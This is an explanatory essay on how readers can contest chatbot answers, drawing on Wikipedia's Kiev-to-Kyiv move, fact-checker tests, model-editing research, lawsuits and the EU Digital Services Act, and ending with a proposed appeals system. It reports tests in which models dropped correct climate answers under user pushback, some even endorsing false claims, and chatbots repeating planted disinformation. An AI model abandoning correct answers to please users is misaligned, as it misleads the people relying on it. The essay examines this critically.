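Several features of a chart help readers challenge it. The date helps them tell a mistake from a later change, and the legend defines what each symbol means. The survey diagram shows what evidence an objection has to outweigh, and a form lets readers submit their objections.

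### How Wikipedia went from Kiev to Kyiv

Correcting a name takes a different kind of evidence from correcting a depth. Wikipedia normally titles an article with the name most common in reliable English-language sources, which isn't always the official one. For more than a decade, some editors repeatedly proposed changing the title of the article on Ukraine's capital from "Kiev", which comes from Russian, to "Kyiv", which comes from Ukrainian. They lost the debates on the article's talk page, where editors discuss changes, because most English-language newspapers still wrote "Kiev". The proposals became so frequent that editors barred new ones until July 2020.

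The evidence for "Kyiv" grew after Ukraine's foreign ministry began a campaign for the spelling in 2018. In 2019 the United States Board on Geographic Names stopped approving "Kiev" for federal use, and the Associated Press, the BBC and The New York Times switched to "Kyiv". When Wikipedia editors reopened the question in 2020, supporters of "Kyiv" could point to these changes. An editor who had taken no part weighed the arguments against Wikipedia's naming rule, and in September the article moved to "Kyiv". Anyone who thought that editor had misjudged the discussion could ask for a review. Another discussion that autumn let "Kiev" stand in articles on clearly historical subjects, such as a military offensive of 1920.

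Wikipedia's process for changing the title of its article from "Kiev" to "Kyiv" was slow and open to outside influence, since a government had lobbied the newspapers whose spellings Wikipedia's editors then counted. But the losing side always knew what evidence would change the result. A reader who types "Kiev" still reaches the article and can look up the old title, the date of the change and each side's reasons.

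A chatbot's user gets much less help in checking or contesting an answer than a reader of a map or a Wikipedia article. Developers usually publish a model's name and the date when its training text ends, and a chatbot that searches the web often links to pages. Some developers also publish guidelines for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how a model should handle contested subjects, which partly serves the purpose of a map's legend. But an answer that comes from training has no source, no date for the claim, and no talk page. Someone who objects to the spelling "Kiev" can press a thumbs-down button but will probably never learn whether anybody read the complaint.

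### Arguing in the chat

The quickest way to object is to tell the chatbot that it's wrong. UNESCO and University College London tested what happens when the user is wrong. For their report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, published in November 2026, researchers disputed correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), they first simply disagreed, then claimed to be experts, and finally offered made-up evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and some came to endorse the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

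About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. Leona Verdadero, UNESCO's lead author, told UN News that models can reverse themselves in eight out of ten cases when a user pushes back, which is easy to misread as eight in ten of all answers. If accuracy fell by 33 points in all, about 26 of those points were lost at the first objection, so most of the correct answers did not change at that stage. This is still a bad result, because a user who only says "I don't think that's right" has given the model no reason to change its answer.

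The made-up evidence is a harder case, because a librarian who couldn't check a forged study might give way to it too. A model has to judge whether new evidence supports a claim, and in the same report even the strongest systems did this correctly only 71% to 77% of the time. Training models never to give way would be a poor remedy, since users are sometimes right.

To judge whether arguing with a model is a good way to correct it, we would also need to know how often models drop wrong answers when a user objects. Suppose a user disputes all 100 of a chatbot's answers, 90 of which are right. If the chatbot apologizes and abandons 30% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, it gives up 27 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so only a quarter of its apologies are for mistakes. Real users object more selectively, which raises that share, but an apology from a chatbot is weak evidence that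 it had made a mistake.

People who already believe something false may be the least likely to get a correction. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tests this by asking chat assistants about each claim both as a fact-checker who wants to verify it and as a believer who wants it confirmed. It cites earlier work which found that AI systems accept misinformation more readily when the question presupposes it.

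Persuading a model to change its answer has little effect beyond that conversation. Nalven (2026), writing on a blog that disputes mainstream climate assessments, gave three models alternative sources and got all three to adopt what he calls climate realism. He complains that the change will be lost when the conversation closes. Most climate scientists would welcome this, but a user's correction of a real error is lost in the same way. Some chatbots keep notes on a user between conversations, which makes the correction last longer, though only for that user.

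### Correcting the page a chatbot reads

A correction on the web can reach everyone whose chatbot finds it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested this by asking chatbots about false claims and fake images before and after it published articles about them. It found 39 major errors in five months.

Across three cases, the number of wrong answers fell from 11 to four. Before Full Fact wrote about an AI-generated picture of the Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II Moon mission, ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Google's Gemini had all called it real. Afterwards, Full Fact listed only the two Gemini models as mistaken. ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model had accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant, but later only Grok did. Four models had misdated a video of a march in London, but later only one did. There was also at least one new error, when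 Grok stated that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Full Fact's articles caused the improvement. Other organisations may have corrected the same claims, and a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next. A stronger test would repeat each question and include some false claims that nobody had yet corrected. If errors about those claims declined at the same rate, the articles would not be the cause.

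Retrieval also finds pages that are wrong. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots on false claims in the news in August 2024 and again in August 2025, after many had gained web search. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports that the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero, while the share on which they repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard blames low-quality pages, some of which Russian disinformation networks had planted for chatbots to find. But its figures also imply that correct answers rose from about 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) likewise reports that the changes made chatbots more accurate on some questions but led them to spread more falsehoods on others.

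Later tests gave mixed results. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported the results of asking chatbots and search engines 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia, including one that Ukraine had shelled its own historic monastery. The chatbots did "surprisingly well". The two tests used different claims, so they don't show that chatbots improved between January and August. Stories that fact-checkers have already debunked are also easier for a search program to get right than new ones.

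Choosing good sources for a model seems to improve its answers more than using a cleverer model does. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which models sorted claims by how true they were. Working from memory, they scored between 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from zero to one that gives every verdict equal weight. Extra reasoning added only about 0.06, and web search did not solve the problem either. The models did much better when the researchers supplied good evidence. A deployer can therefore do a lot to improve a narrow product, such as a health service's chatbot, by choosing reliable sources for it. Someone who corrects a web page can't control whether a general chatbot will use it.

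### Complaining to the developer

A developer can change answers for all of its users, but the method may be crude. In 2023 Brian Hood, the mayor of an Australian shire, learned that ChatGPT had described him as having gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistle-blower in the case. He threatened to sue OpenAI. Late in 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply when it was about to write his name or one of a few others.

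A block of this kind is quick and stops the falsehood, but it also suppresses the true story that Hood helped to expose the bribery. It affects anyone else called Brian Hood as well.

Developers can also use gentler methods, such as adding a line to the model's instructions or including examples of the right answer in post-training. Someone who complains usually can't tell which method the developer used, or whether it did anything, because the answer may have changed by chance or because a new model came out. A complaint about a whole pattern, such as worse answers in one language, is even harder to resolve through a button under a single reply. In the UNESCO and University College London tests, accuracy averaged 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili, so a Swahili speaker would have met nearly twice as many errors as an English speaker and had to report each one separately.

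### Editing one fact inside a model

Researchers have looked for a way to change a single fact in a trained model, much as the navigator changes one depth on a chart. In 2022, Kevin Meng and co-authors published an influential method called ROME, which relies on the finding that certain layers of a model work a little like a lookup table. The model turns a subject such as "Equatorial Guinea" into a list of numbers, *k*. One of these layers multiplies *k* by a large grid of numbers, *W*, and later layers use the result to produce the name of the capital, "Malabo".

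Suppose the later layers would produce "Ciudad de la Paz" if they received a different result, *u*. In a simplified version of the method, the editor adds this to *W*:

(*u* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying the new grid by *k* then gives exactly *u*. For any other subject, with numbers *x*, the result changes by (*u* − *Wk*) times *k*ᵀ*x* / *k*ᵀ*k*. This change is zero if *x* and *k* are at right angles, so the edit doesn't affect unrelated subjects. The real method adds a correction for subjects that overlap.

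The same property makes the edit too narrow. The question "Which country has its capital at Malabo?" starts from Malabo, which has its own numbers, so the edited model may well still answer "Equatorial Guinea". It may also still list Malabo among Africa's island capitals. On a map, moving the capital's star would change the answers to all of these questions, because they are all answered from the same drawing.

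Roi Cohen and co-authors measured the problem in 2023 with a test of 5,000 edits. For each edit, they checked whether related facts changed as they should and whether other facts stayed the same. For instance, an edit that gives someone a new brother should also update the brother's siblings. The editing methods they tried often failed to update the related facts. The much simpler approach of leaving the model unchanged and stating the new fact in the prompt did best, and this is close to what retrieval does.

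Editing a model may fail to correct even the fact being edited. In 2025 Wanli Yang and co-authors found that earlier tests had been too easy because they gave the model the correct beginning of the answer. When the model had to write the whole answer itself, the success rate was 38.5%, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier work. After about a thousand edits in a row, the methods failed badly. A developer with thousands of complaints therefore can't rely on editing facts one by one. It can instead change the training data or post-training for its next model, which affects every user, but it has to check that the old error hasn't come back.

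### Going to law

European data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. noyb, an Austrian privacy group, has used it against OpenAI. Its first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block answers about the person but couldn't correct the date.

In March 2025, noyb filed a second, far more serious complaint, because ChatGPT had told a Norwegian man that he had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for it. The story was false, but it included his full name and true details of his life. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had begun to search the web for people's names and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* reports that the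 case had moved from Norway's regulator to Ireland's, which was still handling it in October 2026, 19 months after the complaint.

Lawyers also disagree about whether an invented statement is personal data. Jansen says it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. That seems sensible, since a statement that readers take as fiction doesn't need correcting. It also means that presenting an invented statement as settled fact could count against the developer. The law may change, too. *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, criticizes a leaked draft proposal by Ireland, which was then chairing meetings of European ministers. The group says the draft would put AI companies' interest in profit above people's fundamental rights.

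In the United States, people have sued for defamation over false answers. In 2023 a journalist used ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and ChatGPT's answer falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from a gun rights group. Walters, who had nothing to do with that lawsuit, sued OpenAI. A Georgia judge ruled for the company in May 2025, finding that the journalist had not believed the answer and had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered a loss.

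A plaintiff whose customers believed the answer would have a better case. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI summary above its search results had stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River said that this was false and had cost it business. Other disputes end in private settlements, which leave no court reasoning for later plaintiffs to use. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta after its chatbot wrongly placed him at the Capitol riot of January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI.

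Lawsuits may also encourage AI companies to rely on general warnings. A notice under every answer that AI can make mistakes helped OpenAI in court, but it gives readers little guidance about which answers to doubt. Like data protection law, defamation law does little for a town or language group that is described poorly, because it mainly protects identifiable people and companies.

The European Union's Digital Services Act is more promising for correcting patterns of error. At the end of August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the Union (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, 2026), and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. For that function, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks,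 pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data, and publish reports (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). It has until January 2027 to comply (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*).

These duties concern risks to society as a whole, and an auditor won't rule on whether one sentence about one village is true. The Act requires social networks and other online platforms to tell users why they removed a post and to hear complaints about the removal. Search engines don't have to do either, so the new classification subjects ChatGPT to an audit without giving its users a right to appeal its answers.

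### A design for contestable answers

A developer could combine the useful parts of the chart, the talk page and the audit. The capital of Equatorial Guinea is a good example, because a decree changed it in January 2026 while ministries kept working elsewhere.

| Part | What a reader could see | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A link to the decree | Links, mostly when the chatbot searches the web |
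| Date | "Checked 1 December 2026" | A training cut-off for the whole model |
| Status of the claim | "Capital by decree; ministries also work in Malabo and Bata" | Occasional caveats in the text |
| Version log | "Malabo until this year; changed after an objection" | Logs for Wikipedia articles and for OpenAI's Model Spec, but not for chatbot answers |
| Appeal with reasons | A case number and a written decision | Feedback buttons and complaint forms |
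| Outside audit | The share of answers that name each city, by language | Tests by groups such as Full Fact and NewsGuard |

A developer could keep a log of contested claims, but not of every sentence, because a model writes each answer anew. Suppose a resident of Bata objects when a model names Malabo as the capital of Equatorial Guinea. A reviewer would first check whether anyone had raised the same point, then decide whether the claim rests on a measurement or an official decision. A capital is set by decision, so the reviewer would look for the decree rather than a better measurement.

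The reviewer would then write a short record with the source, the date and the reason for the change. The search program would give the model that record whenever someone asked about the capital. This avoids the weaknesses of editing, because the model reads the new fact along with the question. The resident would get the written reasons and could appeal a refusal to somebody outside the company. Full Fact says no independent body evaluates chatbots. Such a body could hear these appeals as well as run the audits.

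The developer could also use the record to test later models, asking each one about the capital in 300 different ways, in English and Spanish, before its release. If none of the 300 answers was wrong, the developer could be about 95% confident that the true error rate on such questions was below 1%, because the rule of thumb for this upper limit is three divided by the number of answers. An outside auditor could repeat the test with new wordings, in case the developer had trained the model on the original ones.

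Complaints about emphasis fit this scheme least well. If someone objects that a description of a town begins with its cathedral and never mentions its housing estate, no document can prove them right. A reviewer could still agree that the estate belongs in the answer, or explain why a short answer left it out. For disputed territory, the record could list who makes each claim. In both cases the reasons are more useful than the decision alone, because the next person who objects can respond to them.

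### What appeals would cost

Looking up a record takes time and computing power, and most people who ask for a capital want one line. A developer could look up only claims that someone has contested, and show the date and source only to readers who tap for them. Reviewing appeals costs more. If a chatbot gave a billion answers a day and people appealed about one in a million, it would get 1,000 appeals a day. Handling them would take 100 full-time reviewers at ten appeals each per day, and some would need to read Swahili or Bengali. The largest companies can afford this, but a small developer or a charity probably can't. Smaller organizations could share a register of records, as many mapmakers share a gazetteer.

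Organised groups would use the appeals most, because governments, companies and campaigners have staff to file objections full-time, while the resident of Bata may file one in a lifetime. Wikipedia's practice of weighing arguments instead of counting votes is a partial defence, and a reviewer could treat 10,000 copies of one objection as a single appeal. The register should name any organisation behind an objection, but individuals should be able to stay anonymous, particularly when their objection contradicts a government.

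Objections to true statements are the most dangerous, because a developer could satisfy an angry group by adding "some dispute this" to a sentence about carbon dioxide, or by having the model decline the question. Either change would be easier than a long argument. The rules would therefore have to treat a new caveat or refusal like any other change, with a log entry and supporting evidence. They would also have to keep the status of a claim separate from the number of complaints about it. The Hydrographic Office similarly grades a stretch of sea by the quality of the survey, regardless of what captains would prefer.
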